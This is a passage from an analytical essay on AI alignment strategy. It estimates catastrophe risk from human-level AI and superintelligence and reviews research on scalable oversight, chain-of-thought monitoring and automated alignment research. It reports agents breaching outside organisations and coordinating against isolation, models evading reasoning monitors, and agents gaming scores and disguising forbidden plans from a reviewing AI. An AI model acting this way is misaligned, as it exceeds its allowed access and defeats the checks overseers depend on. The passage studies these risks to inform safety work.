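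A single researcher can't divide a career this way, and should consider what the field as a whole is missing. Irving, for example, thinks many safety staff at AI companies should move to governments or nonprofits, because companies already have a lot of such people and one more adds little. He admits that it would probably be bad if all of them left at once.

Funding several approaches helps less if they can all fail for the same reason, a possibility that *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines. Ten independent projects with a 10% chance of success each have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. If all ten depend on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true, and each has a 20% chance of success if the assumption is true, the chance of at least one success falls to 45%. Debate and other forms of AI-assisted oversight may share the problem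 of obfuscated arguments, so funding several of them is less of a hedge than it seems. Work on a halt is a better hedge against that failure because a halt does not require anyone to supervise a superintelligence.

Some research is useful whichever scenario is true. A proof that one training method fails where another succeeds would help companies choose between them, and a proof that every known method fails would strengthen the case for a halt. Resolution is looking for both kinds of result. It chose to stay outside the AI companies partly so that it will be freer to raise the alarm if it finds only obstacles.

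## How likely and how harmful each failure is

Nobody can calculate r1 or r2 from past cases, since neither human-level AI nor superintelligence exists. People rely instead on expert judgement, the behaviour of weaker systems, and arguments about how much a hostile AI could do before somebody stopped it. Their estimates differ widely, partly because they often answer different questions.

### The risk from human-level AI

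The 2–20% range for r1 comes from a footnote to *The Case Against AI Control Research*. Wentworth writes that he hears many researchers put the probability of doom in that range because they think early AI is about that likely to scheme successfully. This is his impression rather than a survey result. If the range is the researchers' estimate of the total risk from AI, they must think that superintelligence adds little to it, which is the view Wentworth is arguing against.

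r1 could also be higher or lower than the range suggests. The range leaves out catastrophes that don't require scheming, such as a government ordering an AI to wipe out its enemies. But it seems to include early AIs that try to kill people indirectly, for example by sabotaging the alignment of their successors, and the two-stage calculation counts that harm under r2.

McLean interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted to some degree the story in which a misaligned AI seizes power, and two rejected it. The others didn't necessarily disagree with it, since not every interview covered every question. All 17 already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available, so these counts don't measure how common each view is in the field. The interviews are more useful for learning how the experts thought a catastrophe might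 happen.

Adam Gleave thought that an AI no smarter than he was could be a serious threat if it could copy itself and run cheaply. A thousand copies would outnumber most academic departments, and he guessed that no more than 100 people worked on Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. This is a good argument that human-level AI could do great damage, but a weaker one that the damage would be permanent, because the copies would face opponents at least as smart as they are.

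Alex Turner rejected the takeover story. He pointed out that language models usually understand what people want from a few words, unlike the literal-minded genies of older thought experiments. He thought that if an AI did take over, it would be because a person had asked it to. Such an AI would be aligned with its user, so alignment research alone would not remove this part of r1. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1% and expected it to involve a military AI, which would have access to weapons from the start. She was more worried about a permanent concentration of wealth and power, which she thought was about 5% likely.

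### Agents that exceeded their authority

These interviews took place before AI agents had caused serious trouble outside their developers' systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and coordinated it by exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

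The incidents show that AI agents can cause real harm their developers did not intend, well before superintelligence, which settles one doubt about r1. They also count against Turner's view that a human would have to ask for the harm, though only partly, because the agents were being tested on their hacking ability. Clymer's proposal that AIs should monitor one another also looks weaker, because hundreds of agents cooperated when they should not have been able to communicate.

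These incidents are much weaker evidence that r1 is high. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them, which is very different from seeking power. The developers have also contained the problem so far, though not quickly. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. Anthropic disclosed its breaches at least three months after the first one.

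Four contained breaches are also too few to show that containment is reliable. If each had carried a one-in-five chance of catastrophe, there would still have been about a 41% chance of avoiding catastrophe in all four. The real risk was surely far lower, because these agents were too weak to take over. That weakness explains much of the good outcome, and developers can't count on it once their agents match top experts.

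### The risk from superintelligence

McLean also cites a much larger survey, by the research group AI Impacts, in which the median answer of 2,704 machine learning researchers was a 5% chance that human-level AI would be "extremely bad", for example by causing human extinction. The main figures, including the much higher one from MIRI's leaders, cover different things:

| Who gives the figure | What it covers | Probability |
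|---|---|---|
| Researchers Wentworth hears from | Doom, on the view that it comes from successful scheming by early AI | 2–20% |
| Median machine learning researcher, cited by McLean | Human-level AI turning out extremely bad | 5% |
| Belrose, interviewed by McLean | Takeover by an AI | About 1% |
| Belrose, interviewed by McLean | Permanent extreme inequality | About 5% |
| MIRI's leaders | Extinction, if governments don't intervene forcefully | Above 90% |

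An overall risk figure limits what r2 can be, although none of these is an estimate of r2. If an optimist puts the total risk at 5% and r1 is 2%, r2 is about 3%, so the two may be about the same size. If a pessimist puts the total at 90%, r2 hardly depends on r1, since it is about 90% when r1 is 2% and 87.5% when r1 is 20%.

Greenblatt and Stastny's guess about AIs with a good start comes closer, and would put r2 below 10% if that start were certain. But like the other figures, it is a judgement. It combines guesses about how hard alignment is, how careful developers will be, and whether a misaligned AI could win. Many of McLean's interviewees had little confidence in their own numbers, and some thought the question was unhelpful.

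The wording of a question can also change the answer greatly. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey that asked AI academics for the date of full automation in two ways. The median answer was 2047 for when machines would outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for when they would be able to take over every occupation, although the two events sound almost the same. A median of 5% for catastrophe might change just as much if the question were worded differently.

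Expertise does not settle which group's estimates to trust. Machine learning researchers know how to build AI, but most have not studied how it might cause a catastrophe. People who have studied that closely often did so because they were already worried. Treating the average of the two groups' estimates as a measurement would be a mistake. It is safer to check whether a decision stays the same across the whole range of estimates, and the choice between working on human-level AI and working on superintelligence often does not.

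### Whether humanity could survive a hostile superintelligence

Much of the disagreement about r2 concerns what happens after alignment fails. MIRI expects a single misaligned superintelligence to be enough to kill everyone. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that humanity could survive one, because the harm it can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's.

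Barak's example is North Korea. With its present weapons it might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries are far stronger. Barak accepts that a lone superintelligence bent on destroying humanity would succeed. But in a world with many superintelligences, those working for people could stop the hostile ones, much as police and armies now have more resources than criminals and terrorists.

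He treats intelligence roughly as an amount of computing power, which people can use for attack, defence or ordinary business. Better AI makes both attackers and defenders more effective, so defenders should stay ahead if they keep enough of the total computing power. He also expects very large attacks to be disproportionately hard, since killing a thousand people in one attack is harder than killing the same number in many small ones. He thinks that if most AIs are aligned, they will usually discover dangerous technologies first, which gives people time to prepare.

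r2 depends heavily on how many misaligned systems it takes to cause a catastrophe. Suppose there are ten equally powerful superintelligences, each with an independent 20% chance of being misaligned. If one misaligned system is enough, r2 is 89%. If it takes at least five, r2 is about 3%. Two people who agree on how hard alignment is can therefore still differ by more than 80 percentage points on r2.

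Barak's argument is weakest in assuming that systems fail independently. If all ten systems came from the same flawed training method, they might all be misaligned, and r2 in the example would be 20% no matter how many misaligned systems a catastrophe required. AI companies use broadly similar methods, which makes such shared failures more likely. Misaligned AIs might also cooperate against people, as OpenAI's agents did on a much smaller scale.

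The argument also depends on several developers reaching superintelligence at about the same time. Two of McLean's interviewees thought one AI was more likely than many to end up in control. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that if AI begins to speed up its own development, even a small technical lead could become a very large difference in power. In that case, the first superintelligence might have no equal to restrain it.

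Barak grants that the balance may favour attackers more than it does now, and he doesn't claim that safety is guaranteed. He points to the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence that governments can act quickly and impose harsh restrictions in an emergency. But those restrictions came after the virus had spread across the world, and people might not have that long to respond to a superintelligence.

Barak is right that one misaligned superintelligence need not mean extinction, and an estimate of r2 should allow for this. How much this lowers r2 depends on whether most superintelligences are aligned. His argument relaxes the requirement from making every system safe to ensuring that safe systems hold most of the power, which is easier but still requires an alignment method that works.

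### Disasters from which the world recovers

The same reasoning suggests that the world could recover from many disasters caused by human-level AI. People would still have other AIs at the same level, control of most data centres, and the institutions that survived. A successful takeover would be different, because the AIs could then build more capable successors and make their position permanent.

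An AI that escaped without taking over would be an intermediate case. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, Shlegeris suggested that escaped schemers might push developers into building superintelligences they could not control and would otherwise not have built. The escape itself might do little harm but still lead to a catastrophe caused by superintelligence.

Some slower disasters may also be hard to reverse. Gillian Hadfield, another of McLean's interviewees, worried that companies would put AIs into banking, law and other institutions before the AIs could reliably follow social and legal rules. People would then stop trusting the institutions, causing something like a bank run, and in the worst case would withdraw from the economy and grow their own food. Hadfield thought recovery would be hard because nobody has a recipe for rebuilding trust, and cited countries where businesses can't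 get loans because banks don't trust them to repay. Such a collapse need not be permanent, though, and one that lasted a century would be terrible but not an existential catastrophe.

A disaster adds to r1 only in proportion to the chance that the world never recovers from it. Suppose human-level AI has a 2% chance of causing extinction outright and a separate 10% chance of causing a disaster that kills one billion people. Then r1 is 2% if the world is certain to recover from the disaster, and 3% if there is a one-in-ten chance that it never does.

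Suppose a project would halve the chances of both extinction and the disaster. Preventing the disaster adds nothing directly for someone who counts only permanent losses and is sure the world would recover. For someone who counts deaths among the eight billion people now alive, halving the chance of extinction prevents an expected 80 million deaths at the first stage, and halving the chance of the disaster prevents another 50 million. Reducing the risk of disaster then accounts for 38% of the project's value.

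This difference nearly disappears if recovery is uncertain. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the world never recovers, preventing the disaster provides a third of the project's value even for someone who counts only permanent losses. The two people then disagree more about how resilient civilisation is than about ethics. Someone who gives every present and future person equal weight will be close to the first person's view, because so many more people could live in the future.

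Counting only present lives can also make a permanent loss look smaller. Daniel Filan described to McLean a future in which AIs run the world and confine people to something like a wildlife reserve in Australia. Nobody would have to die, but humanity would lose most of what it could have achieved. Someone who also counts humanity's lost future would consider this a full existential catastrophe, even though it might add few or no deaths to the total.

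A recoverable disaster could lower the risk of a permanent one by frightening people into caution. One commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* was conflicted about control research for this reason, since preventing small disasters might also prevent the alarm that would make people take a large one seriously. After the Hugging Face attack, which killed nobody, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. A worse incident might bring a longer pause, but it could also weaken governments, so hoping for one would be reckless even for someone concerned only with permanent losses.

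### How soon superintelligence would follow

A long gap between the two stages has much the same effect as a temporary halt. It prolongs the danger from human-level AI but gives people more time to lower r2.

Experts disagree widely about how long the gap will be. Four of those McLean interviewed thought a very fast transition was likely, and one thought it was unlikely. David Krueger found it highly plausible that the world would go from looking fairly normal to having superhuman AIs out of control in less than a month. Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years. Barak expects abilities to improve so unevenly that people may recognise human-level AI only afterwards, as economists do with recessions, and that powerful agents will be in wide use before anyone has a superhuman safety researcher.

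Eli Lifland, who helped write the AI Futures Project forecasting group's model, forecast how long it would take to get from an "automated coder", which could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company, to superintelligence. He gave a 30% chance that it would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three.

Human-level AI would arrive between those two milestones, because an AI that matches top experts at almost everything can also write code. The gap between human-level AI and superintelligence is therefore no longer than the interval Lifland was forecasting. By his figures, superintelligence has at least a 30% chance of following human-level AI within a year and at least a 60% chance within three.

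These figures partly reflect Lifland's own adjustments. The model gave 26% and 43% with his preferred inputs, and he raised them mainly because it leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

In the model, the speed of the last stage depends largely on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. As AIs improve, their taste gets better, but new ideas become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. For example, if the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months in total when each later one takes 70% as long as the one before, and about 45 months when each takes 20% longer.

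The slower case is close to the model's median, and in 38% of the simulations the doublings sped up. Both figures are for improvements in taste alone. Extra computing power and better coding would make progress faster, so superintelligence could arrive within a few years even if the doublings didn't speed up.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, trusts the model less for this stage than for the date of the automated coder, and even that date can be fragile. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one of the model's 33 inputs could move the date from 2028 to 2049. That input concerns whether the length of the tasks AI can do will keep doubling at a steady pace or an accelerating one.

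The group has since tried to reduce this dependence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds two other ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same answer. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the authors admit that they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views.

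The update also makes the transition somewhat slower, because the earlier model ignored the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better algorithms. Brendan Halstead, a third author, suspects that there are other similar delays, so he gives a 25% chance that the gap between the automated coder and AI that matches top experts cannot be shorter than six months. All of these forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as technically possible. A government that slowed it down could lengthen the gap.

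### What a broader panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Its panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To qualify, a system would have to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Matching the best experts would presumably take longer.

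The panel did not forecast the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, so its dates don't directly contradict a short gap. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, an earlier paper by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), reported that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. But a late arrival of human-level AI doesn't imply a slow transition. Kokotajlo thinks that if human-level AI takes decades, superintelligence might follow extremely quickly, because companies would have built up a vast amount of computing power by then. His group's model, however, tends to combine early arrival with a fast transition.

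The panel may also be underestimating how fast AI will progress. In a survey run from April to May 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. One result this close to the year-end forecast doesn't show that 2050 is wrong, but it makes the panel's late dates a weak basis for assuming there is plenty of time.

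### Whether AI research feeds on itself

A short gap is more likely if AI progress can accelerate without more researchers or computing power, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. More capable AI makes research more productive, which leads to better algorithms and, in turn, more capable AI. Progress speeds up if each improvement leads to a larger one, but the effect fades if the improvements shrink.

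They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. In past data, a model's score rose by roughly 6.5 points when the computing power used to train it was multiplied by about 2.7, and they assume an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They also estimate that algorithms have improved about as fast as research effort has grown. These figures imply that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive, since 6.5 times 15% is about one.

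Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI had made them about four times as productive. A gain of 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, gives that fourfold increase. The engineers probably overestimated, so the true gain may be lower. At 15% per point, the engineers' productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

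The 9% is an average, however, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If it had risen steadily from zero over those 16 points, it would now be about 17%, which is above the threshold. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that the strongest internal model makes them about 12 times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gain would just meet the threshold, but the newer model is probably more than 16 points ahead, which would make the gain per point smaller. METR's much lower estimate, that Anthropic's overall pace has doubled, is also evidence against treating the staff's figure as a gain in research as a whole. The evidence therefore fits a strengthening loop better than one that already sustains itself.

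Cunningham and colleagues list several things that could keep AI progress from speeding up. Better algorithms may need ever more computing power to test and use, easy improvements may run out, and much past progress may have come from better data. Local opposition is already a constraint, with at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used by coding AIs had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a 2025 pilot study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that one broad measure of AI progress would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

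They also think acceleration may come first in narrow skills such as programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Alignment research would then lag behind, as Wentworth expects.

Failing to meet the threshold would mainly make the shortest gaps, of a few weeks or months, less likely. It would not guarantee a long gap, because companies are still adding researchers and computing power. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came out about six weeks after the attack ended. At that pace, a gap of three months would leave time for two such investigations in a row, and a gap of three years would leave time for about 25. AIs could investigate faster, but people would then have to trust them to report honestly on systems much like themselves.

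## Whether a solution for one level carries over to the other

If superintelligence follows human-level AI within months, researchers will have little time to develop new safety methods in between. The value of early work on human-level AI then depends heavily on how much it also helps with superintelligence. In the two-stage calculation, the risk from human-level AI (r1) was set at 10%. For work on human-level AI to be worth as much as direct work on superintelligence, it had to reduce the risk from superintelligence (r2) by half as much as the direct work would when r2 was 20%, and by about 90% as much when r2 was 99%.

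Work on human-level AI could make superintelligence safer in two ways. The methods that make human-level systems safe might keep working on more capable ones. If they don't, safe human-level AIs might still invent better ones in time. Leike's plan for an automated alignment researcher relied mostly on AIs inventing new methods, so evidence that current methods fail on more capable systems would not refute it.

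### Weak supervisors and strong students

Developers usually align a language model by having people rate its answers and training it to give the kind they prefer. This works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues on OpenAI's Superalignment team studied what happens when the supervisor is much less capable than the model it supervises. They had no superhuman model to test, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

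They trained the small model on a task and had it label new examples, which it did with many mistakes. Then they trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. To find out how well the student could have done, they also trained a copy of it on the correct answers. Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − supervisor) / (copy trained on correct answers − supervisor).

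If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student 75% and the copy 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that only matched its supervisor would have recovered none of it.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. On 22 standard language tasks, students nearly always did better than their supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover over 40% when the supervisor was only a little weaker, but almost nothing when it was very weak. When the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

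The method did worst on this last task, which is the closest to real alignment work because developers use such predictions to train their assistants.

Burns and colleagues suggest that students beat their supervisors because a large model has already learned most of what it needs from its earlier training on text, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. A model that can write complicated code, for example, has probably also learned something about how to tell whether the code does what the user asked. If this is right, people supervising a superintelligence would only have to draw out what it had already learned, rather than teach it anything difficult.

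But students also learned their supervisors' mistakes. When a student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it copied the errors more closely. One remedy was to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. On the language tasks, this raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and the strongest student.

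Another remedy was to use a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one. This helped a lot in chess, only a little on the language tasks, and not at all in predicting people's preferences. Plans for each generation of AI to align the next rely on a similar process, so it is discouraging that the chain didn't help with predicting preferences, the task most like alignment.

The experiment was also easier than the real problem in two ways. The models had learned from text written by people, so they had already seen many examples of the human-level performance the researchers wanted, whereas a superintelligence's most important knowledge may not appear in any text. A superintelligence will also probably know a great deal about how people judge things, which could make human mistakes easier for it to copy than a small model's mistakes were for GPT-4.

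Later theoretical work helps explain these results but does not remove the difficulty. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on a student's performance and finds that they come mainly from the supervisor's quality and from training the student too closely on the supervisor's labels. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses how weak labels can bring out knowledge that a strong model already has, but leaves open whether training on one task preserves the model's performance on others. That gap matters for alignment because people could label only a tiny part of what a superintelligence might do.

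### Overseeing a model that resists

The students in these experiments had no reason to deceive anyone. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied the harder case of a strong model that tries to defeat a weaker overseer. They had language models play four games against one another and measured how often the overseer won.

The researchers compared the models using Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games out of eleven. The researchers took the ratings for general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They then fitted curves to the results and estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a model rated 400 points higher in general ability.

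| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among six players by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue for opposite ones | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program that passes its normal tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company over five simulated months | 9.4% |

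At this gap, the judge in Debate learned almost nothing from the debate. The result looks much better than those of the other games because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Smaller gaps gave better results, and more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were not much more persuasive. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because better models more often wrote backdoors that worked.

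These figures already assume that people divide the gap into the best number of steps, with each overseer checking the next model before that model becomes an overseer itself. The whole chain works only if every step does. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the chance of success at one step is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Suppose the two sides are evenly matched when they have the same general ability. An overseer facing an opponent 400 points ahead then has a 9% chance of success. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points lowers the chance to 6%, because each step succeeds only 24% of the time and both must succeed.

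Now suppose the game favours overseers so much that they beat equally able opponents ten times out of eleven. A single step across the 400-point gap then succeeds half the time, while splitting it into two equal steps gives a 58% chance that both succeed. So a series of small steps helps if overseeing is easier than evading oversight, and can do harm if it isn't. People who hope to align superintelligence through many generations of AI need to show that their kind of oversight has this advantage.

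The estimates in the table are not forecasts for real systems. Engels and colleagues told the models to act deceptively, which may differ from real scheming, and an AI that can role-play an escape may be unable to carry one out. They tested single steps and calculated the results of longer chains by assuming the steps were independent. The models are also old. But oversight success fell in all four games as the gap widened, and the paper's main practical advice is sensible. It recommends forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than its opponent does.

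### Reading what a model writes

Present AIs usually write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people one advantage over them. Developers can read this "chain of thought", or have another AI read it, to look for signs of deception. A scheming model might avoid detection by keeping its real reasoning out of the text.

In September 2026 this advantage appeared to be shrinking. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" from previous models in how well people can monitor the model through its written reasoning. OpenAI said in its safety overview that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It took the trend seriously and was still investigating.

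The finding is limited because it comes mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so evasion may be possible mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety and security restrictions.

Astra therefore behaved better in tests while becoming harder to monitor. The better behaviour is good news, but people wanted to read Astra's reasoning partly to check whether good behaviour in tests was genuine. As this check becomes harder, they have to rely more on the tests themselves.

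Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were also alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same parts of a model repeatedly. These loops let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo made this point to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

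Designers can choose to keep an AI's reasoning readable as it becomes more capable, so this evidence doesn't show that monitoring must fail. But they may have to give up some performance. Christiano's standard requires a scalable method to stay effective without adding much overhead, and it now looks doubtful that reading a model's reasoning can meet it.

### AIs that find new methods

If today's methods stop working for superintelligence, the case for working on human-level AI safety depends on whether human-level AIs can develop replacements. Early experiments suggest AI agents can already improve alignment methods when they have a clear score to aim for.

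In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem Burns and colleagues had studied, training a strong model with only a weak one to supervise it. Anthropic reported that two of its researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small open models. Copies of Claude then worked a combined 800 hours over five more days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. The improvement is large, but the strong model was only about eight times the size of the weak one.

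*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a larger experiment, which tested whether agents could correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and inventing facts. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours and shared their results. An agent would read earlier research, choose a training method, write a short paper describing it, and use it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks.

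Several rules made it harder to get a good score dishonestly. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model. A method got no credit if it raised scores on most of the benchmarks but left one unchanged. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were also rejected.

For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and in most cases to automated audits designed to provoke misbehaviour over several turns of conversation. But when agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Good results therefore depended on people having measured the problem in several ways beforehand.

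Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, for ideas on seven of the ten problems. Each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

The comparison was uneven, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' method was the best of about 150 attempts. The highest score among many attempts is likely to be partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a random error with a standard deviation of five points, the top one would appear about 13 points better than it really was. The results on unseen tests show that the agents' success wasn't only luck, but the size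 of their lead over humans is uncertain.

About 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 attempts involved cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a luckier score. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed proposals. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring itself.

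One experiment comes close to a real case of one model generation aligning the next. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 (the two models score 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index). After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had found a set of about 2,400 training examples that brought the early Opus 4.8's score on a safety audit to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

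This is encouraging evidence for small steps. But the early model had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the audit covered only the ten problems Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks, which is how developers make models more capable.

### Research without a score

Much alignment research has no score to improve, so someone has to decide which question matters, what evidence would answer it, and when to abandon an idea. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on these skills with questions from two papers. Humans had already done the research and submitted it to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but the papers were unpublished, so the agents could not find the answers online.

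One question concerned the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a certain type of model is getting data that no longer resembles the data it was built for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for AI use and more for computing. The original authors then graded its paper as they would a conference submission.

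The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about it had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original researchers also found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own, and they found a few minor results interesting.

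They nevertheless rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. The main problem was poor judgement. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, inadequate tests, then presented weak negative results as important findings. One reviewer complained that an agent had tried a few signals without success and then claimed that no such signal could work. Both agents spent less than half of their AI budget.

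The agents also made poor use of criticism. An AI reviewer read their drafts over many rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but mixed the serious ones with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

This suggests that AIs may be better at recognising weak research than at producing good research. If so, developers could use AI reviewers to train better researchers. But as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, so the reviewer might have rejected any paper, and a useful reviewer also has to recognise good work.

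A study of two questions can't establish how well agents do research in general. The human graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, which may do better. The researchers found no significant cheating, and the agents were willing to give up attractive claims when their experiments didn't support them.

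Larger studies give mixed results. On the 40 scientific tasks in *ResearchClawBench* (2026), the best agent averaged 21.5, and choosing the best agent for each task would have raised this only to 25.8. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) is more favourable. Papers by the Claude Code agent averaged 5.45 on its review score, compared with 5.34 for rejected human papers and 5.59 for accepted ones at ICLR, another major AI conference. But accepted and rejected papers differ by only a quarter of a point on this score, so it is a weak measure of quality. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, one automated reviewer had also judged the agents' work favourably, while the human experts rejected it.

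### From checkable problems to the rest

Claude Opus 4.8 did better than experienced researchers when a program scored its methods, but failed when it had to judge its own progress. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't exact. But aligning a superintelligence will probably require a good deal of work in which the model has to judge its own progress.

We would expect an AI that is a good researcher in general to succeed on problems that people can check, but we would expect the same of an AI that is only good at raising scores. Suppose we think the two are equally likely, and that either would succeed on a checkable problem 95% of the time. Even after a thousand successes, we should still think they are equally likely.

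Chen and colleagues call their work comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks measure whether a method works. They accept this limit, saying that their results may not apply to research that people can't easily supervise. Bowkis and colleagues expect such research to contain systematic errors that neither humans nor AIs notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a more general "evaluation gap", in which AI systems often do better in tests than in practical use because the tests leave out much of the difficulty of real tasks.

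The best reply is that researchers can test an AI's judgement on questions whose answers it can't check but somebody else can. The study by Kirgis and colleagues used such questions, since the graders had spent months finding their own answers. An AI that was only good at raising scores should usually fail such a test. If it passed 10% of the time and a good researcher passed 80%, a single pass would turn even odds that the AI was a good researcher into eight to one, and three independent passes would turn them into about 500 to one.

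This is a strong reply to the claim that nobody can ever learn whether an AI does good research on difficult questions. It is not yet very reassuring, because the agents failed the test. Future agents may pass it, but the doubts about testing AIs before a handoff would still apply. Questions that experts can answer may be unlike those that nobody can, and a scheming AI might do honest work only in tests.

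Another reason for hope, from Burns and colleagues, is that a capable model may already know which research is good. Developers would then only have to get it to use that knowledge, which may be easier than teaching it to do research well. But their student models did poorly at predicting human preferences, and predicting whether an alignment method will work on a superintelligence is much harder.

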